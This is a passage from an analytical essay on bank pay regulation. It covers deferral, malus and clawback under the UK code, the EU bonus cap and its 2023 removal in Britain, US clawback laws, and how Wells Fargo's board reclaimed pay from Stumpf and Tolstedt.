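The best-known study of the 2010 code's effect on risk is *Regulation of Compensation and Systemic Risk* by Kleymenova and Tuna (2021). They measured how much each firm added to the risk for the whole system and how badly trouble in the system hit the firm. Both measures rose after 2010 for British banks and for other British companies, but they rose less for the banks. People sometimes wrongly summarise this smaller increase as a fall in systemic risk.

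Chief executives of British banks also became more likely than those of other British companies to leave without being forced out. Kleymenova and Tuna treat this as a possible unintended cost of the code. The departures would be a cost if the banks lost their most capable leaders, but some of those who left may have been the most attracted to risk. If they left for better offers, they were also the kind of manager for whom Hoffmann and his co-authors expect moderate deferral to work.

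Comparing banks with other companies doesn't isolate the effect of the pay rules, because regulators also changed much else for banks after the crisis, most importantly how much capital they had to hold. Any of these changes could have held down systemic risk. Banks' risk had also been extreme during the crisis, which may have left less room for it to rise further. The finance researcher Yerramilli (2025), in slides for an American conference on bank research, lists the British study among those with "confounding effects", meaning that other events could explain the result.

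Sakalauskaite and Harris report that Kleymenova and Tuna also compared British banks with banks in other jurisdictions, and found that banks under the code were less exposed to systemic risk and contributed less to it. Foreign banks went through the same crisis and many similar reforms, so they are in some ways a better control group than British retailers or manufacturers. But the directive behind the British code applied across the European Union from the same date. If pay rules made all European banks safer by the same amount, British banks would show no advantage over other European banks, even though the rules had worked.

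American banks offer a sharper contrast, since the United States did not adopt the same binding rules on deferral. Even that comparison is hard to interpret, because American banking law changed a great deal in 2010 and the euro crisis that followed hit European banks harder. The British finding is best read as weak evidence in favour of the code, because it can't separate the effect of deferral from everything else that happened to banks in those years.

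### Experiments on malus

Laboratory experiments avoid this problem, because researchers can change the pay rule and nothing else. Harris, Mercieca and colleagues (2018), in *How do bonus cap and malus affect risk and effort choice*, ran one for the Bank of England. Participants took more risk when their bonus grew with investment returns but losses cost them nothing. Malus and a cap on the size of the bonus each reduced this risk-taking.

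The effect weakened or disappeared when participants had to reach a high target to get any bonus, according to *How do bonus structures affect risk and effort choices* (2019), a summary on the Bank's staff blog, Bank Underground. This makes sense, because participants who would miss the target by playing safe have no bonus to lose to malus and can only earn one by gambling.

Harris, Tanaka and Soane later ran an experiment with 253 participants and paid some of them according to how they performed against their peers. These participants took more risk, and malus restrained them significantly less. They took less risk when they could get a bonus only if their team avoided a loss. Many banks compare their staff with each other and with rivals, so the rules may have less effect in a real bank than in the simplest version of the experiment. A bank that sets ambitious targets could also weaken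 malus without breaking any deferral rule.

Both experiments tested malus, not clawback. Losing money they already have often bothers people more than missing out on money they expected, so clawback might deter more strongly, but these results can't confirm that. The participants also knew the penalty would apply automatically, which is far from true in a bank.

Deferring a bonus can weaken the incentive to judge risk carefully, which is what regulators want bankers to do. *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking* (Cole, Kanz and Klapper, 2011) reports an experiment with loan officers from commercial banks. Strong rewards for good lending made the officers examine applications more carefully and choose more profitable loans, but deferring the reward weakened this effect.

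### How often banks take pay back

There seems to be no public tally of how often British banks have cancelled deferred bonuses or reclaimed paid ones. The regulatory data behind the 2022 study cover how much banks award and defer, but not how much they later cancel. This gap is serious because, if banks rarely cancel deferred bonuses, a seven-year wait is mostly an inconvenience to staff, who receive slightly higher pay in return.

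Clawback is probably much rarer than malus. The Prudential Regulation Authority expected that banks might use it only when they had too little or no deferred pay left to cancel. By then several years may have passed, the executive may work elsewhere, and the bank has to weigh the cost of a lawsuit against the sum it could recover. It can decide not to pursue a case, because the rule requires only reasonable efforts and lets the bank judge each case on its facts.

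Banks have similar freedom with malus. During the 2025 reform, some banks asked how serious a failure must be before they have to review anyone's pay, and how far up the management chain the cuts should go. The regulator declined to set a threshold because it wanted firms to respond flexibly. Boards therefore decide, and some of them will have approved the risk in question and benefited from it for years.

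## The European bonus cap and its removal in Britain

A bonus cap limits a banker's potential gain but, unlike malus and clawback, does not increase the potential loss. From January 2014 the European Union limited the variable pay of material risk takers at banks to 100% of their fixed pay, or 200% if the bank's shareholders agreed. Britain, then a member, applied the cap to its large banks and abolished it in October 2023.

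Suppose the executive in the earlier example, who gets 1% of each year's profit, also has a salary of £250,000. The executive again chooses between the gamble, at £100m a year, and a safe position at £60m.

| | Fixed pay | Bonus from the gamble | Bonus from the safe position | Yearly gain from gambling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | £250,000 | £1,000,000 | £600,000 | £400,000 |
| 200% cap, same salary | £250,000 | £500,000 | £500,000 | nil |
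| 200% cap, higher salary | £417,000 | £833,000 | £600,000 | £233,000 |
| 100% cap, higher salary | £625,000 | £625,000 | £600,000 | £25,000 |

If the salary stays the same, the 200% cap removes the reason to gamble, because both positions pay the maximum bonus. In the last two rows, the bank raises the salary so that the gamble still pays £1.25m in total. The executive again has some reason to gamble, though less than before. But the bank can take back less if the loss occurs, because under the 100% cap only £625,000 of each year's pay is a bonus, compared with £1m without a cap.

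Banks can also respond to a cap by making bonuses more sensitive to earnings. Jokivuolle, Keppo and Yuan, in *Bonus caps and bankers’ risk-taking*, fitted a model to data on large American banks and found that, because of this response, a cap would barely reduce risk at the median bank. It would have a sizeable effect only at the few banks where bonuses were extremely high relative to salaries.

### Allowances in place of bonuses

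The cap affected pay most in Britain. De Angelis, Doshi and colleagues (2026), in *Deregulating Banker Pay*, collected pay figures from banks' annual disclosures. In 2011, variable pay at British banks averaged about 200% of fixed pay for senior managers and 260% for other material risk takers. Both averages fell below 100% when the cap took effect. At banks elsewhere in the European Union, the average was already well below 100%, so most had little to change.

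Because the cap did not limit total pay, British banks could make up for smaller bonuses with role-based allowances, regular payments that are attached to a job and do not depend on results. The European Banking Authority, which coordinates bank regulation across the Union, accepted an allowance as fixed pay only if the bank set the amount in advance and could not revoke it. An allowance that the bank could cancel after a scandal would have counted towards the cap. The cap therefore encouraged banks to move pay into a form that was not subject to malus or clawback.

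British regulators had opposed the cap during the European negotiations. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *CP15/22* (2022), the consultation paper that proposed abolishing it, gave evidence of a shift from bonuses to fixed pay. When a banker's bonus reached 175–200% of fixed pay, the banker's fixed pay grew much faster than other people's the following year, mostly through allowances. At large banks with the 200% limit, just under 10% of material risk takers were in that range. The regulator also objected that banks can cut bonuses in a bad year but have to keep paying salaries and allowances, which leaves less money to absorb losses.

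The case for a cap rests mainly on theory and laboratory work. Hakenes and Schnabel showed in a 2014 model that a cap can curb excessive risk-taking when bankers expect a bailout, and the Bank of England's experiments also suggested that a cap can reduce risk-taking. As the Prudential Regulation Authority pointed out, fixed pay did not rise to compensate in either the model or the experiments. The table suggests that a cap could still do some good when fixed pay does rise, so it matters what happened at actual banks.

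### Risk at European banks after 2014

Colonnello, Koetter and Wagner (2023), in *Compensation Regulation in Banking*, studied 45 large European banks in 14 countries from 2010 to 2016 and found no reduction in risk-taking after the cap. Because the cap took effect across the whole Union at once, they had no uncapped European banks to use as a control group. Instead, they used pay reports to find banks with executives whose 2013 contracts allowed a bonus of more than 200% of fixed pay, and compared them with banks whose contracts already complied. In their 2019 draft, only 24 executives at nine banks were over the limit, some with contracts that allowed up to about 700%.

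The affected banks cut maximum bonuses and raised fixed pay, so executives' expected total pay hardly changed. More of the affected executives left, mostly at banks that were doing badly. The most experienced and best-paid were no more likely to leave than others, although the industry had warned that the best people would go.

According to the draft, risk at the affected banks rose after the cap. Their share prices became more volatile and moved more closely with the market. The cost of insuring their debt against default rose, as did their expected losses in a market crash. The result held when Colonnello and colleagues used the 25 largest American banks as the control group. De Angelis and his co-authors describe the study as a comparison with American banks, but that comparison was only a secondary check.

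One possible reason is that a banker with a guaranteed income has less to fear from a bad outcome. Koetter said that such pay "acts like insurance" and called for the cap's abolition in *Study on Europe's top bankers*, a summary from his research institute. The draft tested this explanation against two others, laxer monitoring of loans and higher fixed costs, and the data supported only the insurance explanation. That support is weak because the test showed only that executives' pay had become safer, which the cap would have caused whether or not it changed anyone's behaviour.

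Other events around 2014 could also explain the rise in risk. European banks began adopting new international rules on capital and liquidity (Basel III) that year, and the euro debt crisis had hit some of them much harder than others. Tighter American regulation again complicates the comparison with American banks. When Colonnello and colleagues compared only banks in the same country and year, the increases in default risk and systemic risk remained, but the increase in share-price volatility was no longer statistically significant. This comparison still can't remove differences between the nine affected banks, which were mostly large and international, and smaller banks in the same country.

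The published article is more cautious than the draft. It calls its evidence "only suggestive" and reports that risk did not fall, without stressing that it rose. This conclusion is sounder given that the evidence comes from nine banks, but it supports Koetter's call for abolition less than the draft's findings would.

### Britain removes the cap

Liz Truss's government announced on 23 September 2022 that it would abolish the cap. The announcement was part of the "mini-budget", a package of tax cuts that set off turmoil in British financial markets. The regulators consulted on the plan and removed the cap from 31 October 2023 but kept the rules on deferral, malus and clawback. Each bank still had to set its own appropriate ratio of variable to fixed pay. By August 2024 Barclays was allowing its senior bankers bonuses of up to ten times salary.

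The Prudential Regulation Authority expected banks to move pay back from allowances into bonuses, where they could reclaim it. It also thought that British banks would find it easier to recruit, since the main financial centres outside the European Union had no such cap. Only twelve organisations responded to the consultation, and most supported removing the cap. One proposed banning role-based allowances instead, which would have closed the most obvious way around the cap but still allowed banks to raise ordinary salaries. Triodos Bank objected that abolition would lead to excessive pay, which it thought damaged the industry's reputation and increased inequality, although the cap had never directly limited how much bankers earned.

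### Did banks become riskier?

The cap's removal offers a better test than its introduction, because banks in the European Union remained under the cap and could be used as a control group. De Angelis and colleagues compared the two groups from 2021 through 2025. They looked for changes after the government's announcement in September 2022 and again after the regulators' final decision in October 2023.

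De Angelis and colleagues found no significant change in tail risk after either date. The cost of insuring British banks' debt did not rise significantly relative to that of European banks, although for shorter contracts it began to rise gradually in early 2025. Losses on the worst 5% of trading days did not change significantly either. The researchers suggest that stricter regulation since the crisis may be holding risk down, or that tail risk takes time to appear. The second explanation is hard to dismiss, because two years of share prices tell us little about a disaster that might happen once in several decades.

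Beta, which measures how strongly a company's shares move with the market as a whole, did rise. Shares in a bank with a beta of 1.4 would typically fall 14% when the market falls 10%. Compared with the period before September 2022, British banks' betas were about 0.3 higher relative to those of European banks after the first announcement and 0.2 higher after the second. British banks' betas averaged 1.42 over the five years.

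De Angelis and his co-authors attribute the increase to bonuses. Executives who are paid for good results but dislike risk have reason to prefer risks that follow the market, because they can offset these in their own investments but can't easily offset a risk specific to their bank. Consistent with this, the bank-specific part of share-price volatility did not increase.

British banks also borrowed more. Their liabilities rose relative to those of European banks by 0.57 percentage points of total assets after the first announcement and 0.78 points after the second. Shareholders' capital at the British banks averaged about 6% of assets, so 0.78 points is roughly an eighth of that capital. When a bank has less capital for the same assets, any change in the value of those assets moves its share price more. An eighth less capital could raise a beta of 1.3 by nearly 0.2, so the increase in borrowing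 may explain much of the later rise in beta.

The timing gives some reason to doubt that bonuses caused either change. The larger rise in beta came first, while the cap was still in force. Executives may have acted in anticipation of its removal, but the mini-budget shook British markets at the same time. Each estimate of beta uses a year of daily prices, so those weeks of turmoil affect the figures until autumn 2023. De Angelis and colleagues reply that the increase in beta lasted much longer than the turmoil. They also checked whether Brexit could be responsible and found that the rise in beta after the 2016 referendum reversed within three quarters.

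Another limitation is that the share-price results depend on just six British banks. When De Angelis and colleagues assigned the "British" label to banks at random 1,000 times, they almost never got an effect on beta as large as the one they had found. The result is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but some other event that affected all six banks could have caused it.

### Competition for bankers

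Supporters of abolishing the cap expected British banks to become more valuable once they could design pay more freely. De Angelis and colleagues found no significant gain in share returns, but the estimate is very imprecise and is compatible with a gain of 20 percentage points. Return on equity, which is profit as a percentage of shareholders' capital, fell by about 2.6 percentage points relative to European banks.

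Their explanation is that the cap had restrained competition for staff. When one bank offers a trader more money, its rivals have to pay more to keep their own traders, and the bank that made the offer ignores this cost to the others. Thanassoulis set out the argument in a 2012 model, in which limiting bonuses can make all banks safer by holding down what they pay. Acharya, Pagano and Volpin added that competition lets bankers change jobs before their risks go wrong, which makes it harder for employers to tell skill from luck. If the cap did restrain competition, removing it could leave banks paying more for the same people.

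Pay did go up. The table shows changes at British banks relative to European ones between 2022 and the two years after abolition.

| | Top managers | Other senior managers |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed pay | −15.4% | no significant change |
| Variable pay | +32.1% | +24.2% |
| Total pay | +18.7% | +16.6% |
| Average increase in total pay per person | $2.49m | $0.75m |

Top managers therefore had more pay subject to malus and clawback, as the regulators had hoped, but they were also paid more overall. Among less senior material risk takers, total pay rose by about $65,000 per person, and the balance between bonuses and fixed pay did not change significantly. The comparison covers eight British banks, but its 2025 figures come from only seven of them and six European banks.

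These increases are too small to explain the fall in profitability. The average British bank in the study had about 47 senior managers and 580 other material risk takers. Even if every senior manager had received the extra $2.49m, the cost would be about $155m a year. The fall in return on equity is roughly $1.7bn a year at an average-sized bank. Competition may have pushed up pay among other staff too, but most of the fall probably has another cause.

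De Angelis and colleagues tested whether the cap lowered pay when it began in 2014. Pay per employee fell by about 10% at British banks and 19% at banks elsewhere in the European Union, relative to American banks. They take this as a sign that the cap gave banks more bargaining power with staff. But pay fell further in the countries where the cap required little change, which suggests that the euro crisis or the shrinking of European banks mattered more.

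Executives might also have used the reform to award themselves more money. De Angelis and his colleagues think self-interest can't be the full explanation, because top managers' fixed pay fell and the increases extended well below the boardroom. Competition and self-interest could both have contributed, and pay figures alone can't separate their effects.

After Britain abolished the cap, bonuses rose most at the banks that had relied on them most before it. De Angelis and colleagues divided the British banks by how heavily they had relied on bonuses in 2013, the last year before the cap. Top managers' variable pay as a percentage of fixed pay rose by 141 percentage points at the banks that had relied on bonuses most, and by 69 points at the others. They attribute this to a "bonus culture" that survived nearly ten years of regulation. With so few banks in each group, the difference could equally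 come from the kind of business they do, since banks that competed with Wall Street for traders in 2013 probably still do.

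## Clawback laws in the United States and the Wells Fargo case

When Britain removed its bonus cap, it kept the rules that require banks to try to reclaim bonuses after serious failures. The United States also has clawback laws, but the two in operation cover companies in every industry and apply only when the accounts contain errors. Congress wrote a third law to address excessive risk-taking at financial institutions, but it still has no final rule sixteen years later. In the best-known American case, at Wells Fargo, the board took back pay under the bank's own contracts and policies.

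| | Section 304, Sarbanes-Oxley Act (2002) | Section 954, Dodd-Frank Act (2010), and Rule 10D-1 | Section 956, Dodd-Frank Act (2010) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Corrected accounts, where misconduct caused the error | Corrected accounts, whether or not anyone was at fault | None until regulators write a rule |
| Who must repay | Chief executive and chief financial officer | All current and former executive officers | None yet; the law covers financial institutions with at least $1bn in assets |
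| Look-back | 12 months after the faulty accounts came out | Three financial years before the correction | None yet |
| Amount | All bonuses and share awards, plus profits on share sales | Only the excess over what correct figures would have paid | None yet |
| Enforcer | Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | The company, under threat of losing its stock exchange listing | Six federal agencies |
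| Status in late 2026 | In force | In force | No final rule |

### Two laws about misstated accounts

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 304, listed in the U.S. Code as *Forfeiture of certain bonuses and profits*, applies when misconduct forces a company to restate (correct and republish) its accounts. The chief executive and chief financial officer must repay every bonus and share award they received in the 12 months after the faulty accounts came out, along with any profit from selling the company's shares in that time.

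The law can require executives to return pay even when the misconduct was not their own. In *SEC v. Jensen*, a federal appeals court held that the two officers must repay even if other people at the company were to blame, according to a summary by FindLaw (2016). The SEC, which regulates American securities markets, had already used the law this way. *SEC Succeeds in Faultless Clawback*, by the lawyer Posner, describes a chief executive who agreed to return $2.8m although the SEC had not charged him with misconduct.

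Courts have held that only the SEC can sue under section 304, so its force depends on how willing the SEC is to bring cases. The SEC can also exempt anyone it chooses. Davis Polk's *SEC Decides Not to Pursue Clawback Actions Against Executives Who Reimbursed Company* reports that it declined to act in two cases where executives had already repaid their companies. More recently, officials have shown less interest in cases without fraud. Gibson Dunn's *Securities Enforcement 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) quotes a former acting head of enforcement as saying that the SEC was not looking at companies that make an honest mistake and fix it. Section 304 requires misconduct by someone, not necessarily the executive, but the SEC may become less willing to pursue executives who were not personally involved.

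Section 954 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American law passed in response to the financial crisis, does not require misconduct for a clawback. The SEC took twelve years to implement it. Its *Listing Standards for Recovery of Erroneously Awarded Compensation* (2022), usually known as Rule 10D-1, requires nearly every company listed on an American exchange to adopt and follow a policy of reclaiming pay that executives received because of wrong financial figures. Exchanges must delist companies that do not comply.

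Suppose a company reports a profit of $500m when the true figure is $400m, and pays its chief executive a bonus of 1% of profit. The chief executive receives $5m and, a few months later, makes a $3m profit selling shares. If misconduct caused the error, section 304 requires repayment of the full $8m. Rule 10D-1 requires the company to recover only the extra $1m, but it applies even if the error was an innocent mistake. It also covers pay from the previous three years and applies to the other executive officers, including any who have since left.

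Recovering only the excess makes sense if the aim is to return money to shareholders, which is how the SEC understood the law, but it only weakly deters deliberate fraud. An executive caught inflating profits repays the extra $1m and keeps the $4m that an honest executive would have earned. Without a further penalty, such as a fine or dismissal, an executive can gain from cheating and can't end up worse off than one who reported honestly.

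The rule is much stricter about what happens after an error. A board may forgo recovery only if paying outsiders to pursue the money would cost more than the amount owed, if recovery would break certain foreign laws, or if it would cause a retirement plan to lose its tax status. The company may not indemnify executives for what they repay or cover the premiums on insurance against it. Some commenters on the draft wanted the SEC to also bar executives from buying such insurance with their own money, but the rule does not.

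Companies can still limit how much pay is at risk. Rule 10D-1 covers pay that depends on a financial measure, such as profit or the share price, but not salaries or shares that vest only with time. The SEC expected that some executives might ask for less incentive pay or for more pay in total. The concern is realistic, because British bankers got higher pay when regulators made them wait longer for their bonuses.

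### How often companies use the rule

Companies reported only two clawbacks under Rule 10D-1 in 2024 and eight in 2025, according to a filings analysis in the National Law Review's *SEC Compensation Recovery Rule* (2026).

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that marked an error correction on their annual report | 289 | 235 |
| Companies that marked a restatement requiring them to check executives' pay | 53 | 90 |
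| Clawbacks | 2 | 8 |

Four other companies disclosed in 2025 that they were still working out whether anyone owed money. Fewer than one in ten of the companies that reported reviewing whether they had to recover pay in 2025 reclaimed anything. Many accounting errors don't affect the measure used to set the bonus, and a company that paid no bonus has nothing to recover. Companies may also have chosen measures that a restatement is unlikely to change. The counts don't show which of these explanations apply, and they cover only the rule's first two full years.

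*Is the SEC Clawback Rule Unlawful* (2025) argues that the SEC's rule is much broader than Congress authorised and that a court should set it aside if the SEC does not revise it. Mayer Brown's *SEC Sends Three Rulemaking Proposals for OIRA Review* (2026) reports that clawback requirements were among the areas for possible reconsideration at an SEC roundtable on executive pay in June 2025.

So far the SEC has proposed changing only what companies disclose. Its *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026), proposed on 13 November, has a section on clawback disclosure, but its list of rules to amend does not include Rule 10D-1. Most companies would report the pay of two named executives instead of five or more. This might make clawbacks harder to follow, because companies currently have to disclose each decision to forgo recovery from an individual only for named executives. If the SEC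 adopted the proposal in 2027, most companies would not have to use the new format until 2029, according to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026).

### The missing rule on bank pay

Neither of these laws would make the executive in the earlier example repay anything after the £2bn gamble, because they apply only when a company has to restate its accounts, and the bank reported both its profits and its loss correctly. Section 304 was already in force when Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers collapsed, but it recovered none of their executives' bonuses.

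Congress aimed section 956 of the Dodd-Frank Act at decisions like this one. It requires six agencies to prohibit incentive pay that encourages inappropriate risk-taking because the pay is excessive or could lead to a material loss (Troutman Pepper, 2024). Institutions would also have to tell their regulators how they pay people.

The agencies proposed a rule in 2011 and a much stricter one in 2016. The 2016 version would have made senior executives at the largest institutions wait four years for at least 60% of their bonuses. Institutions would have had to consider cutting deferred pay (malus) after inappropriate risk-taking, even if it had not led to a loss. They could have clawed back pay for seven years after it vested, whereas the British seven-year period starts at the award. Clawback would have applied only to fraud, intentional misrepresentation and misconduct that caused significant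 harm, so the main sanction for a reckless but honest decision would have been malus.

The six agencies must act jointly, so any one of them can block the rule. Four of them revived the 2016 text in 2024, but the Federal Reserve and the SEC did not join. The chairman of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, said the proposal would not advance until every agency signed on, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Some banking agencies seek to once again place restrictions on incentive compensation* (2024).

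On 20 February 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, urged the regulators to finish the rule, as ABA Banking Journal's *GAO* (2025) reported. Eleven days later the deposit insurer, by then under Republican control, withdrew its support. That September the SEC moved the rule to its long-term agenda. Dunshee (2025), in *Reg Flex Agenda*, a blog post for pay specialists, described it as dead "for now". Under the agencies' 2010 guidance, banks should balance risk and reward in their pay plans, but the guidance sets no minimum deferral or clawback period.

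### What changes when companies adopt clawbacks

Many companies adopted clawback policies before Rule 10D-1 required them, so researchers could compare adopters with other companies. Chan, Chen, Chen and Yu (2012), in *The effects of firm-initiated clawback provisions on earnings quality and auditor behavior*, found that after adoption, companies restated their accounts less often, and auditors reported fewer serious weaknesses in their controls and charged lower fees. DeHaan, Hodge and Shevlin (2013), in *Does Voluntary Adoption of a Clawback Provision Improve Financial Reporting Quality?*, reached a similar conclusion and also found that adopters were less likely to report profits that just met or beat analysts' forecasts, which can be a sign of manipulation.

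The companies chose to adopt these policies, and a board that wants better accounts may take other steps to improve them at the same time, which makes the policies' effect hard to isolate. Matching adopters with similar companies reduces this problem but can't remove it.

A fall in restatements is also an unreliable measure of success, because a clawback gives executives a reason to resist restating. Pyzoha tested this in an experiment with financial executives, published as *Why Do Restatements Decrease in a Clawback Environment?* (2015). Executives with more of their pay at stake were less willing to accept an auditor's view that the accounts needed restating, though a high-quality auditor reduced the effect. Companies can also correct an error less prominently by revising the old figures in their next report. Rachel Thompson wrote in a 2019 post on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog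 that the number of misstatements corrected through restatements had fallen dramatically. Rule 10D-1 partly deals with this problem by covering such revisions too.

Executives may also switch to a kind of manipulation that requires no correction to the accounts. Companies can flatter their profits by adjusting accounting estimates, such as how many customers will fail to pay, or by changing what the business does, for example by cutting research or offering discounts to bring forward next year's sales. Auditors can challenge an estimate, but they can't object to a cut in research that the accounts report correctly. In a later study, *Substitution between Real and Accruals-Based Earnings Management after Voluntary Adoption of Compensation Clawback Provisions* (2015), Chan and colleagues found that companies that adopted clawbacks manipulated estimates less but changed their business activities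 more to raise profits. Total earnings management did not fall. Profitability and share returns improved at first, but the gains reversed after about three years.

This result is a serious problem for clawbacks that depend on restatements. Cutting useful research to protect a bonus harms the company more than an optimistic estimate does, but a restatement will not reveal those cuts.

Investors nevertheless seem to like clawbacks. When the SEC proposed its rule in 2015, companies without a clawback policy gained about 0.6% in share value relative to companies with one, according to a study by Bakke and colleagues that the SEC cited. Iskandar-Datta and Jia found gains of between 0.79% and 1.23% when companies adopted policies voluntarily, with the largest gains at companies that had previously restated their financial statements. Both studies measured reactions over a few days, when investors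 could not have known about any later cuts in research.

Risk matters more for banks, but there is less evidence on it. *Clawback Provisions and Firm Risk* (Babenko and colleagues, 2023) found that companies with clawbacks invested and borrowed more cautiously and became less risky. Although clawback policies mostly concern accounting errors, many voluntary ones also covered misconduct, and an executive who could lose past pay has more reason to avoid trouble of any kind. This caution benefits a bank's creditors and taxpayers, but shareholders of an ordinary company, who can spread their money across many firms, may lose if executives turn down good but risky projects.

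Most of these studies recorded only whether a company had a clawback. Erkens, Gan and Yurtoglu (2018) argued in *Not all clawbacks are the same* that this misses the main point, because some policies have almost no force. A weak policy might cover only the chief executive, require proof of fraud and leave the board free to do nothing. They scored policies on features like these and found that reporting improved at companies with strong clawbacks, with little sign of improvement at companies with weak ones. Companies that adopt strong policies are probably already more committed to honest accounts, so the comparison may exaggerate the policies' effect.

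The SEC's review of existing policies found that 95 of the 100 largest American public companies had one, but most disclosed policies covered fewer people than Rule 10D-1 does. They often excluded former executives or required some fault before pay could be recovered. By the standard of Erkens and colleagues, the rule is strong on coverage and on the board's duty to act but weak on triggers, because a company can comply with a policy that covers only restatements.

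### Wells Fargo's sales targets

Wells Fargo, one of the four largest American banks, judged its retail business by cross-selling, or how many of its products each household used. John Stumpf, chief executive from 2007, promoted a goal of eight products per household. Carrie Tolstedt ran the retail division, the Community Bank, which set sales targets for branches and ranked managers against each other. Under this pressure, thousands of employees opened deposit accounts and ordered credit cards for customers who had not asked for them.

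In September 2016 Wells Fargo paid $185m to settle with two federal regulators and the city of Los Angeles. It had dismissed about 5,300 employees over the previous five years for improper sales practices. The bank first estimated that about two million accounts might be unauthorised, and in 2017 it raised that estimate to 3.5 million.

The bank's independent directors published their own investigation in April 2017. They traced concerns inside the bank back to at least 2002 and blamed the sales culture, Tolstedt's resistance to scrutiny and Stumpf's reluctance to act against her. The board first saw sales practices on a list of significant risks in February 2014, shortly after the *Los Angeles Times* reported on the problem. In May 2015 managers told the board's risk committee of 230 dismissals. The directors said they learned the true number of dismissals only from the 2016 settlement.

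Directors have an interest in showing that managers misled them, and they could have read the newspaper coverage themselves. But Tolstedt's later criminal case supports their account on the most important point. Even by that account, two leading directors had told Stumpf by the end of 2015 that Tolstedt should go, but she stayed in charge until July 2016, when the bank announced her retirement and Stumpf praised her as a model of its culture.

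Neither clawback law helped recover pay from Wells Fargo's executives. The unauthorised accounts had brought in only a few million dollars in fees, far too little to make a bank of that size restate its profits. They did inflate the cross-selling figures that the bank promoted to investors, and the SEC later penalised the bank for misleading investors. But those figures were not part of the audited financial statements, so correcting them could not trigger section 304. Rule 10D-1 did not yet exist, and it would have made no difference.

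### What Stumpf and Tolstedt lost

The board instead used the terms of the bank's share awards and its own clawback policy. It cancelled both executives' unvested shares in September 2016 and took more back after the directors' investigation.

| | John Stumpf | Carrie Tolstedt |
|---|---|---|
| Unvested shares the board cancelled in September 2016 | $41m | $19m |
| Pay the board took back in April 2017 | $28m, already paid | $47m, in stock options not yet exercised |
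| Payments to regulators and the court, 2020–23 | $20m | $22m |
| Total | $89m | $88m |

The first row is malus, and Stumpf's $28m is clawback in the strict sense. Tolstedt's options fall between the two. The board reclassified her departure as a dismissal for cause, which cancelled options she had held for years but not yet exercised. Stumpf and Tolstedt had already received only about a fifth of the $135m that the board took from them.

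These are large sums even for bank executives. Stumpf earned about $19m a year, so he lost between four and five years' pay. Tolstedt earned about $9m in 2015 and lost nearly ten times as much. Both remained rich. When Stumpf resigned in October 2016, after the first cancellation, press estimates put his shares and retirement benefits at over $130m. The later clawback and fines would have left him with more than $80m. Tolstedt's shares and options were worth about $125m when she announced her retirement, and her losses would have left her with over $35m. These figures ignore taxes, later changes in the share price and any savings from earlier pay.

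At a hearing in September 2016, Senator Elizabeth Warren noted that Stumpf had held an average of 6.75 million shares while the practices continued, and that the share price had risen by about $30, giving him a gain of over $200m. Most of that gain had little to do with the unauthorised accounts, since bank shares generally recovered strongly in those years.

The fines came much later than the clawbacks. In January 2020 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, fined Stumpf $17.5m and banned him from banking for life. He also paid the SEC $2.5m. Tolstedt contested the charges until 2023, when she accepted a ban and a $17m fine and paid the SEC about $5m. Federal rules stop a bank from covering its executives' fines in cases brought by banking regulators, so Wells Fargo could not reimburse the $17.5m or the $17m. The bans had little practical effect, because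 Stumpf was 66 and Tolstedt had not worked in banking for more than six years.

Tolstedt was also the only senior executive convicted of a crime over the scandal. She pleaded guilty in 2023 to obstructing a bank examination. A memo for the board's risk committee, which the bank's regulator also received, had left out how many employees had lost their jobs and how few suspicious cases the bank investigated. Her conviction covered only this concealment, because setting unrealistic targets and leaving them in place for years was not an offence. Prosecutors asked for a year in prison, but the judge sentenced her to three years' probation, including six months of home confinement, and a $100,000 fine.

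In January 2025 the Comptroller's office ruled against three less prominent executives who had refused to settle. It fined the Community Bank's former risk officer, Claudia Russ Anderson, $10m and banned her from the industry. It fined the former chief auditor, David Julian, $7m and another senior auditor, Paul McLinko, $1.5m. These fines were at least twice what the office had sought in 2020. The executives' job had been to detect or challenge misconduct in the division, so the case depended on what each should have done. Such penalties have become easier to challenge since the Supreme Court ruled in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) that the SEC must go before a jury to obtain fines for fraud.

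The directors themselves lost much less. Shareholders sued them and other executives on the bank's behalf, and insurers paid the $240m settlement.

### Did the executives have reason to worry?

The penalties, which cost Stumpf $89m in all, could have deterred him if he had thought them likely. Suppose a tenth of the $69m in pay that the board took from him, or about $7m, had depended on tolerating the sales practices. He should then have expected to lose money by tolerating them if the chance of losing the $89m was above 8%. If the whole $69m had depended on them, the chance would have had to exceed 78%. The lower figure is probably closer to the truth, because Wells Fargo was profitable without the unauthorised accounts and would have paid its chief executive well anyway.

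The threat existed on paper for at least part of the time. By the early 2010s, Wells Fargo's share awards let the board cancel unvested shares if an executive harmed the bank's reputation through misconduct or failure to supervise risks. JPMorgan Chase also set a precedent when it took back about two years' pay from several employees after a large trading loss in 2012. But Wells Fargo's sales culture took shape in the early 2000s, well before such terms were common, and the Comptroller's fines relied on general powers that regulators had rarely used against the head of a large bank.

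The board's behaviour suggests that the threat was not very credible. It knew about the Los Angeles lawsuit from May 2015 but took no pay from Tolstedt that year or when she announced her retirement. It first cancelled awards on 27 September 2016, a week after senators asked Stumpf at a televised hearing why the bank had not done so. An executive deciding in 2012 whether to lower the sales targets would have had to foresee the scandal, the hearing and the board's reversal.

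## The UK Senior Managers Regime: how it assigns responsibility

Under Britain's Senior Managers Regime, in force since March 2016, each bank must decide in advance which manager is responsible for which part of the business, and tell the regulators. At Wells Fargo, by contrast, the board worked out which executives to blame only after the scandal became public. The idea for the regime came from *Changing banking for good* (2013), the final report of the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards. Parliament set up this commission of MPs and peers in July 2012, after banks were caught manipulating LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate.

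### One fine for HBOS

The Commission also investigated HBOS, a bank formed in 2001 when Halifax merged with Bank of Scotland. HBOS nearly collapsed in 2008 and survived only because Lloyds bought it and taxpayers put in capital. UK Parliament's *Failure of HBOS linked to “colossal failure of senior management”* (2013) summarises the Commission's findings that, between 2008 and 2011, bad loans cost the corporate division about £25bn and the Irish and Australian businesses £14.5bn. The treasury division, which managed the bank's own investments, lost another £7.2bn. The Commission concluded that these losses would have made HBOS insolvent even without its borrowing problems.

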